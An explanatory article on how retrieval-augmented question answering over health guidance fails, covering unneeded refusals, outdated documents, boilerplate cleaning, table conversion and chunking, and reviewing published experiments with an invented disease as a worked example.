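# How retrieval-based question answering over health guidance fails: refusals, wrong answers, and the effect of cleaning and splitting the documents

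## How a retrieval system answers a health question, and where it can go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by first searching a fixed set of documents, called the corpus. A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) then writes an answer from the passages found. Health agencies, hospitals and charities use RAG so that people can ask questions in ordinary words and get answers based on official guidance. The corpus may be one charity's leaflets or a whole government website. GOV.UK Chat, which the British government has been developing since 2023, covers guidance spread over hundreds of thousands of pages. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced that the tool was opening to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app.

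Retrieval systems mainly fail by replying "I don't know" when the corpus contains the answer, or by confidently giving a wrong or incomplete answer. Either failure can start at almost any step between the original document and the final reply, and the reply rarely shows which step caused it.

### Why health bodies prefer a search to a model's memory

A language model has a good deal of medical knowledge, fixed in its parameters when its developer trained it, but health guidance changes. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) maintains hundreds of guidance documents for the public and for professionals, according to *How we are pioneering artificial intelligence applications in public health* (UKHSA, 2025). UKHSA researchers Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Healthy LLMs?* that institutions revise this guidance regularly and that advice differs between institutions and places,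 which makes it hard for a model's knowledge to stay accurate and current.

When an agency changes its advice, it can update a retrieval system by replacing a document in the corpus, and the next answer can draw on the new text. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for public health bodies that have to revise advice during an outbreak. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the guidance, and this would have to be repeated with each revision. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (Ceresa, Bertolini and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre, describes fine-tuning as potentially the most powerful option for a specialised task, but also the least flexible and usually the one that needs the most computing.

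Retrieval also lets readers check an answer against its sources. GOV.UK Chat, for example, cites the pages it draws on. But a system can cite a real page that does not support the sentence it is attached to. Readers must also trust the source documents, because retrieval cannot correct errors in them. When the White House launched the chatbot America.gov in September 2026, it promised answers "only from official government sources". Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, noted that its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

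### One passage on its way through the system

The following passage is invented, and so is the disease.

> **Carrow fever: advice for households › Preventive treatment › Adults**
>
> If you share a home with someone who has Carrow fever, take one dose of the preventive antibiotic. Take it within 48 hours of the ill person's first symptoms. Do not take it if you are pregnant. Call the health protection team the same day instead.

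Suppose an adult asks, "My flatmate has Carrow fever. Do I need to take anything?" A good answer includes three points: the adult should take one dose of the drug, they should take it within 48 hours of the flatmate's first symptoms, and anyone who is pregnant should call the health protection team instead of taking it.

Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders start by choosing the documents it will search. GOV.UK Chat filters pages by their metadata (facts about a page, such as its type and date) to favour current and authoritative ones. Suppose a 2023 leaflet on Carrow fever remains as a PDF in an archive folder, and gives a limit of five days where the current page gives 48 hours. If nobody filters it out, the corpus holds both limits. LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, a guide from the makers of a popular toolkit for building these systems, lists duplicate, outdated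 and conflicting versions among the common faults; one symptom is that the same question gets different answers at different times. The opposite mistake is to leave out the current page, which no later step can recover.

Next, software converts every document to plain text. Web pages are fairly easy, since their code marks the headings. PDFs are harder because the format records where the characters sit on the page, but often not the order in which to read them. To get a usable result, Harris and colleagues gave a vision model an image of each PDF page alongside the roughly extracted text. In the Carrow fever leaflet, the warning about pregnancy may be in a shaded box. A simple extraction tool could move that warning to the foot of the page, after a paragraph on washing bed linen. No words would be lost, but "Do not take it if you are pregnant" would seem to refer to the linen.

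Cleaning removes boilerplate, the repeated text that carries no guidance, such as menus, page headers, footers, legal notices and reference lists. Some teams write fixed rules for this. NORC's *THIA* (2026) describes a health information assistant, built at a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that applies rules and can add a pass by a language model. If cleaning leaves a menu containing the word "pregnancy" on every page, every page looks slightly relevant to a question about pregnancy. Removing too much may be worse, because the remaining text still reads well and the gap is hard to notice. For example, a rule that deletes any line found on dozens of pages will remove the menus, but it will also delete "Do not take it if you are pregnant" if the agency prints that sentence on all its antibiotic pages.

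The system then splits each document into chunks, which it indexes and retrieves as units. Fixed-length splitting cuts the text after a set number of characters or tokens (words or parts of words), usually with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. Ceresa and colleagues give 100, 256 and 512 tokens as typical sizes. Structure-based splitting cuts at the document's headings, sections or paragraphs. The UKHSA researchers split their 1,150 documents at headings, which produced 20,488 chunks. A fixed-length cut could split the invented passage just after "first symptoms". The first chunk would then contain an instruction that looks complete but lacks its exception, and the second would open with "Do not take it" without naming the drug or the disease.

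*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this fault. The question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it too low to be useful. A common remedy is to copy the headings above a passage into its chunk as a "heading trail", so that an isolated sentence about pregnancy still carries the words "Carrow fever" and "Preventive treatment". Both GOV.UK Chat and the UKHSA work keep the headings this way.

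An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. NORC's assistant uses 1,024 numbers per chunk. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The index stores the chunks beside their embeddings. If the Carrow fever advice shares a long chunk with notes on laundry, pets and school attendance, the embedding represents a blend of all four and is a poor match for a question about antibiotics. Poor matches can also come from a maintenance error covered in the LlamaIndex checklist. If a team changes its embedding model without rebuilding the index, questions that used to work suddenly bring back irrelevant text.

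All of that happens before anyone asks anything. When the question arrives, the system embeds it with the same model, ranks the chunks by closeness, and keeps the top k, meaning the k highest-ranked chunks. Many systems use hybrid retrieval, which merges the ranking by embeddings with a second ranking by shared keywords. Feldman and colleagues score each chunk with this formula:

score = α × 1 / (60 + rank by embeddings) + (1 − α) × 1 / (60 + rank by keywords)

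Here α is the weight given to the embeddings. An embedding model that was not trained on the name "Carrow fever" may rank general pages on fever first and the needed chunk 12th. With k = 5, the language model would not receive that chunk. Keyword search, which matches the rare word "Carrow" directly, might rank the same chunk first. At α = 0.5, its merged score is 0.5/72 + 0.5/61, or about 0.0151. A general fever page that ranks 3rd by embeddings and 40th by keywords scores 0.5/63 + 0.5/100, or about 0.0129, so it ranks lower. Some pipelines add a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates and can move a needed chunk into or out of the top k.

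The system now builds the prompt, which is the text given to the language model. It contains the question, the top k chunks and some instructions, typically to answer from the chunks alone. GOV.UK Chat sends each chunk with a description of its page and the headings above it. Space is limited, and if the builder caps the prompt's length, it may include the chunk with the health instruction but omit the chunk with the exception, which ranked a few places lower. If the 2023 leaflet is also in the top k and the prompt gives no dates, the model receives two time limits and has no way to determine which one is in force.

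In the last step, the model generates an answer. Even with the right text in the prompt, it may leave out the exception, or change "within 48 hours of the ill person's first symptoms" to "within 48 hours of contact", which is a different deadline. It may also add a dose in milligrams from its training data, or reply that the guidance does not cover the question. GOV.UK Chat runs a separate check on responses after generation, and its makers acknowledge that no such application is completely foolproof.

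In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) compiled an early list of these faults from three of their own systems. The faults range from content missing from the corpus to answers that omit points the model had been given. Leung and colleagues later expanded the list to 16 error types, adding faults in splitting and reranking, but deliberately excluded faults in the corpus itself. This is a large omission for health guidance, because an out-of-date leaflet can pass through every later step without a problem.

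### The possible outcomes

Results fall into categories according to whether the corpus holds the answer, whether the needed chunk reached the top k, and whether the system answered or refused. The table shows these categories with counts from an invented test of 100 questions, 80 of which the corpus can answer.

| Corpus holds the answer? | Needed chunk in the top k? | System answers | System refuses |
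|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 57 correct and complete answers; 9 wrong or incomplete answers despite good evidence | 6 unneeded refusals |
| Yes | No | 4 answers without evidence | 4 unneeded refusals |
| No | No (there is none) | 5 answers without evidence | 15 warranted refusals |

An "I don't know" reply is an unneeded refusal if the corpus answers the question and a warranted refusal if it doesn't. The ten unneeded refusals in the table have two causes. In six cases, the model had the text it needed but failed to use it. In the other four, the model received no text that answered the question, so it followed its prompt correctly by refusing, and the fault lies in the search or in the preparation of the documents. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how well models use the text supplied to them, counts a refusal as "over-abstention" only if that text was sufficient. Published rates of this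 kind therefore leave out refusals caused by a poor search.

The person asking and the operator see the same words in all 25 cases, and the operator can tell the cases apart only if someone searches the corpus for the answer. The LlamaIndex checklist recommends checking the retrieved chunks first. If the answer is missing from them, the likely fault is in splitting, indexing or search; if it is there, the next things to check are the prompt and the model.

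An answer without evidence is one the model gives when the needed chunk is missing. It may still be correct, because the model can draw on its training, but neither the user nor the agency can be sure of that. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its retrieved text as having sufficient context if the text supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, the 2023 leaflet is sufficient context for the answer "within five days". If the search returns the old leaflet and misses the current page, the reply will be wrong even though it cites a source and looks well supported.

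In real systems, some replies also fall between an answer and a refusal. When GOV.UK does not hold a complete answer, GOV.UK Chat may give a partial one that points to the closest guidance. Its makers consider a partial reply with its limits stated, or no reply, better than a misleading one.

### Measures of search and of answers

Recall at k is the share of questions for which the needed chunk is among the top k results. In the invented test, the search returned the needed chunk in the top 5 for 72 of the 80 answerable questions, so recall at 5 is 0.90. For the other eight, the language model never received the needed chunk, so even a better model could only have guessed or refused.

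Precision is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant to the question, so if one chunk in five is relevant, precision is 0.2. The two measures trade off because raising k makes the needed chunk more likely to appear but also adds irrelevant text to the prompt. Feldman and colleagues count only one chunk as correct for each question, so precision at 5 can never exceed 0.2, and they instead report how often the correct chunk comes first.

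Recall can also overstate how well a system works. Suppose a bad split puts the exception about pregnancy in a second chunk, and the test counts only the first chunk as the target. If the search returns only the first chunk, the test records a success even though the exception never reaches the prompt.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 75 of 100, or 75%. The best coverage for this test would be 80%, because the corpus has no answer to 20 of the questions, and a system that answered those too would be making things up or relying on memory. Coverage should therefore be reported with the share of given answers that are right. If none of the nine answers without evidence happens to be correct, that share is 57 of 75, or 76%.

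Faithfulness is whether the supplied passages support everything in the answer. If the scorer counts statements, an answer with three of its four statements supported scores 0.75. Feldman and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which a single claim from outside the guidance fails the whole answer. Completeness is whether the answer contains every point of the guidance that the question needs. An answer with two of the three points about Carrow fever scores 0.67, or fails under an all-or-nothing rule. Published scores for either measure are hard to compare without knowing how the researchers counted.

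Neither measure guarantees that an answer is right. "Take one dose within 48 hours of your flatmate's first symptoms" is entirely faithful, but it could lead a pregnant reader to take a drug that the guidance tells her to avoid. An answer based on the 2023 leaflet can be faithful to the leaflet, cover everything relevant in it, and still give the wrong deadline. Because checking answers by hand is slow, many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The reliability of the scores then depends on how well the judge grades.

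### What makes health guidance hard to search

Much of a guidance document is background and operational detail rather than advice, and the search has to pick out the advice. Harris and colleagues started with 20,488 chunks, kept only those that contained a public health recommendation, dropped the very long ones, and were left with 7,946.

Health advice is often written in forms that processing easily damages. A dose table makes sense only while each number stays attached to its row and column. If the table is flattened into a line of text or cut off from its header row, "20 to 29 kg" may end up next to the dose for a different weight, and "100" may lose its unit. Exceptions tend to follow the rule they limit, in another sentence or on another page, so the two are easily separated when the document is split or the passage with the exception ranks too low to be retrieved.

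Limits on who the advice is for can be even easier to lose. In the invented passage, the word "adults" appears only in the heading. Without its heading trail, the chunk reads as an instruction to anyone who shares a home with an ill person, and a parent who asks about a six-year-old may receive the adult dose. Some of the guidance that Harris and colleagues collected applies to the whole United Kingdom and some to a single country within it, and a passage taken from the middle of a page may also not show which.

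Superseded versions are hard for a retrieval system to distinguish from their replacements because the text is so similar. The two Carrow fever documents might differ by a single phrase, so their embeddings would be almost identical, and ranking by meaning could not reliably put the current one first. The system needs a date or status label to separate them, which someone has to record and keep up to date.

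One topic may also have several audiences. Harris and colleagues sort their documents into clinical, professional, public and mixed-audience guidance. For Carrow fever, the advice to pregnant readers on the public page is to call the health protection team, while a page for doctors might list an alternative antibiotic and the blood test to order first. Both pages are current and correct, and they match the question. A system that merges them could give a patient a prescribing instruction meant for a doctor, with an accurate citation.

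## Experiments on cleaning and converting the documents

Many teams decide how to convert and clean their documents out of habit. In *RAGit*, El Bachyr, Ezzini and colleagues (2026) write that developers often choose their settings by rule of thumb and treat preparing documents as an implementation detail. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) also notes a lack of studies that test text extraction and splitting together.

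Researchers who run experiments usually change several things at once. For example, the system in *PDF Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) removes headers and footers, reformats tables, adds captions to images and uses fine-tuned models. No published health study appears to have removed boilerplate without changing anything else. The evidence on boilerplate therefore comes from other fields, and the evidence from health studies is mostly about tables.

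### How boilerplate harms a search

An embedding represents everything in a chunk, including any menu or legal notice that cleaning left behind. The following calculation simplifies real embeddings by treating each one as the sum of two perpendicular vectors, one for the content and one for the boilerplate.

If the content has a weight of 0.6 and the boilerplate a weight of 0.4, the combined embedding has a length of √(0.6² + 0.4²) = √0.52, or about 0.72. Two chunks from one website, one about Carrow fever (the invented disease from the previous section) and one about hip replacements, have no content in common, so without boilerplate their cosine would be 0. If both contain the same menu, it adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to their dot product, which makes them look somewhat alike, with a cosine of 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31.

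The menu also lowers the scores of good matches. A question that matches the Carrow fever content perfectly would score 1 against a clean chunk, but only 0.6/√0.52, or about 0.83, against the chunk with the menu. A clean chunk that matches the question less well, at 0.85, would then outrank it. This happens because chunks contain different shares of boilerplate. If the shares were equal, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. The scores of short passages fall most, since the menu takes up more of the chunk. If the weights are 0.4 for content and 0.6 for boilerplate, the perfect match falls to 0.55.

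Boilerplate does further harm when it resembles the question. For example, a menu may list "pregnancy" when someone asks about Carrow fever in pregnancy. Suppose the question has a cosine of 0.8 with the Carrow fever content and 0.6 with the menu. A menu-only chunk then scores 0.6. A clean chunk of related guidance that has a cosine of 0.7 with the Carrow fever part of the question scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so it ranks lower. If five pages each produce a menu-only chunk, they can keep the related guidance out of the top 5.

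*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system for writing fact-checking articles, reports that some of the system's source web pages had no real content, only menus, cookie banners and paywall messages. The system discards a document if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the claim's is below 0.25. This rule measures relevance to the claim, so a menu that shares enough vocabulary with the claim could still get through.

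Real government documents provide some evidence of this clustering. Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, compared the embeddings of administrative decisions, many of which officials write from shared templates. Most decisions had many very close neighbours. When they sorted the embeddings into clusters, the document at the centre of a cluster nearly always contained template text.

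Some of that closeness must reflect subject matter, since two approvals of official travel are about the same thing. The embedding model may also exaggerate it, because the model reads only the first 256 tokens of a text and the median decision has 2,806. Unless the team split the decisions first, the embeddings mostly represent letterheads and opening formulas. Antoniou and colleagues did not test whether removing the templates improved the answers.

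### Cleaning that removes too much

Health documents often put important facts in footers and footnotes, where websites put clutter. The footer of a Carrow fever page might read "Applies in England only. Last reviewed March 2026", and a footnote to its dose table might read "Halve the dose in kidney disease". A rule that deletes footers and footnotes would remove the country, the review date and the dose exception. The system could then tell someone with kidney disease to take the full dose. If the rule deleted a whole passage instead, the system would probably refuse a question it could have answered.

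A language model can clean more flexibly than a fixed rule, but a loosely worded prompt creates the same risk. *DRAGON* (2025), a project on generating data for retrieval systems, used Qwen2.5-72B to clean text from web pages and PDFs, with a prompt to remove footers, irrelevant metadata, terms and conditions, and "incomplete sections" while keeping the text true to its original meaning. In a medicines leaflet, a section with only the line "Not for children under 2" could easily look incomplete.

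Models can also leave much of the boilerplate in. Antoniou and colleagues asked two models to separate template text from the content of each decision. By the team's measure, GPT-5 recovered 75.6% of the boilerplate and GPT-5-mini 58.2%. To check the separation, the team swapped the extracted content between pairs of decisions that shared a template and compared the results with the originals. With GPT-5, only about 1% of the words differed. GPT-5 seems to have erred by leaving boilerplate in rather than taking content out, which is the safer mistake for health guidance.

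Some health projects rely on people to correct errors that software misses. In *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, Nguyen, Aparicio and colleagues (2024) used web text-extraction tools to gather text from 60 sources, then divided it into about 73,000 passages. Annotators edited the passages where necessary. The trial examined how mothers used the chatbot, so it does not show whether the cleaning helped.

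### Boilerplate removal tested separately

*BRIGHT+* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of boilerplate. It used seven collections of web pages from an existing search benchmark, on subjects ranging from biology to robotics. The pages still contained links such as "Home" and "Contact Us". The benchmark had split them into 511,497 chunks, about a quarter of them shorter than 100 tokens.

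The team used separate prompts to have a language model remove the boilerplate and split the text again wherever the topic changed. They tried each step alone and then both together. The table shows the results for one keyword search method (BM25) and three embedding models. The scores are average nDCG at 10, a measure out of 100 that is higher when more of the relevant chunks appear in the top ten and when they rank higher within it.

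| Search method | Original chunks | Cleaned only | Split again only | Cleaned and split again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.2 | 9.7 | 18.7 | 17.7 |
| BGE | 15.2 | 15.6 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| GritLM | 20.6 | 10.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 45.2 | 42.6 |

Cleaning alone barely changed the average scores of two methods and roughly halved those of the other two. The effect also varied widely by subject. With Qwen2, cleaning raised the biology score from 30.6 to 44.8 but lowered the psychology score from 24.6 to 12.7. Splitting the text again accounted for all of the average gain, and adding cleaning to it lowered every score slightly.

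This result is surprisingly poor, because the cleaning used information that no health agency would have. The benchmark marks which passages contain the answers to its questions, and the team used a cautious prompt on those passages and an aggressive one on everything else. This made the cleaning less likely to damage the text needed to answer the questions.

The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of removing boilerplate, because cleaning probably also changed where the text was split. The team split the cleaned text with the benchmark's original rule, which depends on line breaks and length, and cleaning changes both. The new splits may explain some of the losses.

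Chen and colleagues also had a model write answers from the retrieved chunks and a model judge score them out of 100. The average score was 58.4 with the original chunks, 60.2 after splitting again, and 60.4 after both cleaning and splitting again, so cleaning added 0.2 points. They recommend splitting without cleaning by default, and using the full process only when accuracy justifies the extra processing.

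These results suggest that the mechanism in the toy calculation can have a small effect in practice, though they do not refute it. Removing menus might help health websites more, because their menus name diseases and groups of patients, which people also ask about. An agency would have to test this on its own corpus, but on present evidence it should not expect removing menus to fix a system that answers badly.

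### The hepatitis C experiment

The most detailed health experiment on document preparation is by Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on the European guideline for treating hepatitis C. Two liver specialists wrote 20 questions. Ten, such as whether to treat the infection during pregnancy, relied on the guideline's main text. Five, such as whether the blood thinner apixaban interacts with the antiviral drugs, relied on its tables. The other five described a patient and asked what to do.

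The team asked the model each question five times under each of six conditions, for 100 answers per condition. The same two specialists marked every answer as either completely accurate or not, without knowing which condition had produced it. They disagreed on 5% of the answers and settled those by discussion.

| What the model received | All questions (100 answers) | Text (50) | Tables (25) | Patient scenarios (25) |
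|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Guideline as plain text extracted from the PDF | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Page headers and bibliography removed; table images converted to CSV files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Consistent structure throughout; tables rewritten as lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| The same text, with instructions on how to read it | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
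| The same, with 54 example questions and answers | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The rise from 67% to 78% can't be attributed to cleaning alone, because in the same step the team also converted the table images by hand into CSV files, which separate the values in each row with commas. The text questions are a better measure of the effect of removing the headers and bibliography, since they depended least on the tables. Accuracy on those questions rose from 86% to 90%, or two more correct answers out of 50.

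The largest gain on table questions, from 60% to 96%, came in the next step, when the team turned the tables into lists. To see why this might help, suppose the Carrow fever guidance has a table of doses by weight. The text extracted from a PDF might read "10 to 19 kg 20 to 29 kg 50 mg 100 mg", which separates the weights from their doses. In a CSV file, one row reads "20 to 29 kg,100 mg", which keeps the pair together but leaves the column names at the top of the file. As a list, the same row reads "Child's weight: 20 to 29 kg. Dose: 100 mg", which makes sense without the rest of the table.

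Even this gain has more than one possible cause, because in the same step the team labelled every title, recommendation and block of supporting text, and gathered the recommendations for each topic into a list. Either change could also have caused the rise in accuracy on the patient scenarios, from 72% to 84%.

The published p-values overstate the strength of the results because they match a chi-square test that treats all five answers to a question as independent. A model that misreads a table once is likely to misread it again, so the answers are not independent. The number of correct table answers rose from 15 out of 25 with the CSV files to 24 out of 25 with the lists, and two questions could account for all nine extra correct answers.

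The study also compares each condition only with the question-only baseline. Under the same test between neighbouring conditions, the overall rise from 67% to 78% is not significant by the usual standard (p of about 0.11), but the rise on table questions from 60% to 96% is (p of about 0.006). A test that accounted for the repeated questions would probably weaken both results.

The experiment did not test retrieval, although the paper's title calls the method retrieval-augmented. The team put the whole guideline in the prompt without splitting it, so there was no search step that could miss the needed passage. The results may therefore understate the value of cleaning, because a bibliography can take up places in the top k results when a system uses search, whereas here it could only distract the model. The study also classes every inaccurate answer as a hallucination, so it gives no count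 of unneeded refusals.

The 99% is best read as what was possible with one guideline that experts had restructured by hand and questions that the same team had written. An agency with hundreds of documents could not prepare them all this way.

### Faults in the Joint Research Centre's system

Ceresa and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested a complete system, including the search step, using language models available in mid-2024. Subject experts asked it questions about three small collections of documents, which covered microplastics in soil, digital models of patients, and viruses that kill bacteria. The report mostly describes faults rather than counting them, but it shows how poor document preparation affects answers.

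The splitting step ignored table boundaries and cut large tables apart, so the system could not extract their contents correctly. Some retrieved chunks came from the papers' reference lists, and others contained author and citation details from the first page. Reference lists are more troublesome than other boilerplate, such as menus, because a list of papers about digital twins contains many relevant terms and can closely match a question without answering it.

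One example shows how incomplete conversion leads to a refusal. An expert asked which antibiotic met the most resistance in a certain infection of dogs in Finland. The answer, penicillin, appeared only in a figure, which the system could not read. Better search would not have helped, because the converted text did not contain the answer. The system replied that the context gave no direct information, but mentioned resistance figures for two other antibiotics. It then made up another user question, about a different bacterium in Spain, and answered that too.

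Some ways of phrasing a question also considerably changed the quality of the answer or caused the system to find no answer. Ceresa and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and readers cannot work it out from the scores because the marking scale gives both "no answer" and "incorrect answer" 0 out of 5.

The experts found that the original pipeline often missed relevant passages. It selected only three to five chunks from the whole collection, so it could leave out the best passage in one document when several from another ranked higher. The team therefore built a second pipeline, called SHy, that searches each document separately and passes on relevant text from each. This suits questions that require surveying the whole collection.

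The second pipeline was slower and supplied too many references, even when a single document contained the answer. When asked where neurologists use digital twins, it named some relevant diseases but then went off topic to discuss virtual reality. The expert rated the answer 2 out of 5 and suggested that five unrelated references might be the cause.

SHy changed how the system searched but did not repair the documents. Pieces of reference lists still appeared among its chunks, and the team left the handling of tables to a future version. They also removed questions about tables, figures and subheadings from the scoring. For the collection on digital models of patients, this removed four of the 19 questions. Nine of the remaining 15 answers (60%) scored 4 or 5. Counting the four table questions as failures would lower the share to 47%.

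### Whether newer tools have solved the problem with tables

Kresevic and colleagues rewrote the hepatitis C tables partly because GPT-4 read them poorly as images. In a preliminary test, it extracted the relevant information from table images with 16% accuracy, ranging from 0% for graphical tables to 48% for tables containing only text.

Later tools do much better with ordinary tables. For *Meet Your New Client* (2025), Simmering, Tabino and colleagues wrote 468 questions about 41 slide presentations, mostly on computer science and market research. They used four software tools to convert each presentation to text, from both the original slides and a PDF copy where the tool accepted both. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick or Qwen2.5-32B then answered the questions from the full text, and a language model marked the answers.

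| Where the answer was | Accuracy, from the worst to the best combination of tool and file type |
|---|---|
| Text | 93 to 96% |
| Tables | 77 to 95% |
| Diagrams, including flow charts | 54 to 89% |
| Data charts | 17 to 70% |
| Images | 8 to 73% |

Six of the seven combinations scored above 90% on tables. The seventh, which used a tool that broke the tables in PDFs into loose snippets of text, scored 77%. The same tool scored 92% when it worked from the original slides, where it kept the tables intact. Keeping each value attached to its row and column therefore still mattered in 2025, but most tools did it automatically by then. The models also read these tables in table form, so nobody had to rewrite them as lists.

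This weakens the 2024 result for tables stored as text in the file, but less clearly for tables stored as pictures, which Simmering and colleagues counted as images. No combination answered more than 73% of the image questions correctly, and some tools failed to describe certain images at all. The questions were also easier than many in medicine, since each needed only one element of one slide. No published study appears to have repeated the hepatitis C experiment with a current model, so it is unknown how large the gap still is for clinical tables.

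In *From PDF to RAG-Ready*, Marques dos Santos, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 ways of preparing 36 Portuguese administrative documents, using 50 questions and 50 runs of each method. Accuracy was 86.2% with plain text from the PDFs, 91.3% with text prepared by hand and 94.1% with the best automatic method. This suggests that the manual work in the hepatitis C study may no longer be necessary. On questions that depended on tables, basic splitting scored 33 percentage points below splitting that followed the documents' headings. Even a model that reads tables well can fail if it receives only part of one. The splitting and the added descriptive labels mattered more than the choice of conversion tool.

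Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, studied the same problem in 26 clinical guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization and Britain's NICE. They made each table row its own chunk and added the table's caption and column headers to it, much as the hepatitis C team had done by hand. Hybrid retrieval put the correct element in the top 5 for about 75% of the 83 questions that depended on tables, compared with 51% when the chunks were the extracted elements without added context.

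The method did worse on questions about ordinary text, at 44% against 54%, because it combined several paragraphs into one chunk. The study measured only the search and did not check any answers. A program generated the locations counted as correct, and people reviewed only 40 of the 199 questions.

Lin and Du also tested ColPali, a model that searches images of whole pages instead of extracted text, which should avoid extraction errors. It placed the right page in the top 5 for only 50% of the questions, compared with 88% for their own method. This is only one model, but the result gives health agencies little reason yet to stop converting their PDFs to text.

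Flow charts remain a weak point, although guidelines often use them to set out treatment decisions. Lin and Du converted the flow charts in only one English guideline. Their method ranked the right element in the top 5 for two of the 15 questions that depended on a flow chart. For a question about short-term insulin treatment in newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, the needed page ranked 67th because the system had not converted the decision chart on it.

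## Experiments on how documents are split

After converting and cleaning its documents, a team has to decide where to split them into chunks. A bad split can cause the system to refuse a question unnecessarily or to give confident advice that leaves out an exception.

The experiments on medical text are small, and the best known has serious flaws. Much larger experiments have compared splitting methods on encyclopedia articles, novels and scientific papers, and in several of them simple methods did about as well as elaborate ones.

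### How the methods work

Fixed-length splitting divides a document by token count alone. With chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 100, the first chunk covers tokens 1 to 512, the second covers 413 to 924, and so on. This method takes almost no time and works on any text, but it can cut mid-sentence.

A common variant, recursive splitting, sets a maximum length and cuts between paragraphs where possible, between sentences if a paragraph is too long, and at commas and semicolons if a sentence is too long. Some studies call this "fixed-size" splitting, so baselines with that label can be quite different.

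Sentence splitting turns each sentence, or a few consecutive sentences, into a chunk. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of five sentences. Paragraph splitting cuts at line breaks, so it depends on the conversion software preserving them.

Heading-based splitting starts a new chunk at every heading and adds the heading trail to that chunk. If a section is too long, the software splits it further and gives each piece the same trail.

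The three remaining methods try to split documents according to meaning. Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) tested a version of each at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and reported the results in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*.

- **Clustering by meaning** separates the document into sentences and gives each a list of numbers that reflects its words. It then groups similar sentences, wherever they appear in the document, and joins each group into a chunk.
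- **Single-statement splitting**, which researchers usually call proposition chunking, has a language model rewrite the text as short factual statements. Ideally each statement makes sense alone, and the system indexes it separately.
- **Similarity-based splitting** reads the document in order and compares each sentence with the chunk so far. In the Mayo version, a new chunk starts when the cosine similarity falls below 0.8 or the chunk reaches about 500 words. Software then writes a short header for each finished chunk.

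A generated header is similar in purpose to a heading trail, but the wording comes from software instead of the agency. For the Carrow fever passage, a header such as "Preventive antibiotic for households" would help the search but omit the agency's restriction to adults.

### How a cut can lose an exception

The text of the invented Carrow fever passage is 46 words long. Fixed-length splitting with chunks of 30 words and an overlap of five produces these two chunks:

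> If you share a home with someone who has Carrow fever, take one dose of the preventive antibiotic. Take it within 48 hours of the ill person's first symptoms. Do

> ill person's first symptoms. Do not take it if you are pregnant. Call the health protection team the same day instead.

The flatmate's question, "Do I need to take anything?", closely matches the first chunk. The second chunk names neither the disease nor the drug, so it may rank below dozens of others. The overlap is too short to help. It would have to be 13 words to reach back to "antibiotic" and 21 to reach "Carrow". A 21-word overlap would more than triple the amount of text in the index.

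Overlap can also take up space in the prompt. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) compared overlapping and non-overlapping chunks with a limit on the total amount of retrieved text. In English, overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered recall by 3.0 and 3.9 points, although the 3.0-point loss could be due to chance.

Clustering by meaning loses the exception differently. Suppose the page also tells pregnant readers to let someone else wash the ill person's bedding, and gives other reasons to call the health protection team. The clusters might be:

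> **Treatment:** If you share a home with someone who has Carrow fever, take one dose of the preventive antibiotic. Take it within 48 hours of the ill person's first symptoms.

> **Pregnancy:** Do not take it if you are pregnant. If you are pregnant, ask someone else to wash the ill person's bedding.

> **Contacts:** Call the health protection team the same day instead. Call the team if a baby in the home has a fever.

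Each chunk now has a single subject, which suits the embedding model, but the treatment chunk no longer includes the exception. A reader who mentions her pregnancy will probably get the second chunk as well. The danger is greatest for a pregnant reader who does not mention it.

Heading-based splitting would keep all four sentences together under "Carrow fever" and "Adults". It would still separate the rule from the exception if the agency had put the exception under its own heading, such as "Who should not take the antibiotic". Tables split across chunks lose their meaning in much the same way.

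### The Mayo Clinic experiment

Gomez-Cabello and colleagues merged chapters from four plastic surgery textbooks into one document about nose surgery. They then tested four versions of a question-answering system on 30 questions that patients commonly ask after the operation. The versions split the document differently, but all used the same embedding model and passed the top 5 chunks to Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote the answers. That model is no longer available, as Zhou and colleagues found when they tried to repeat another experiment that used it.

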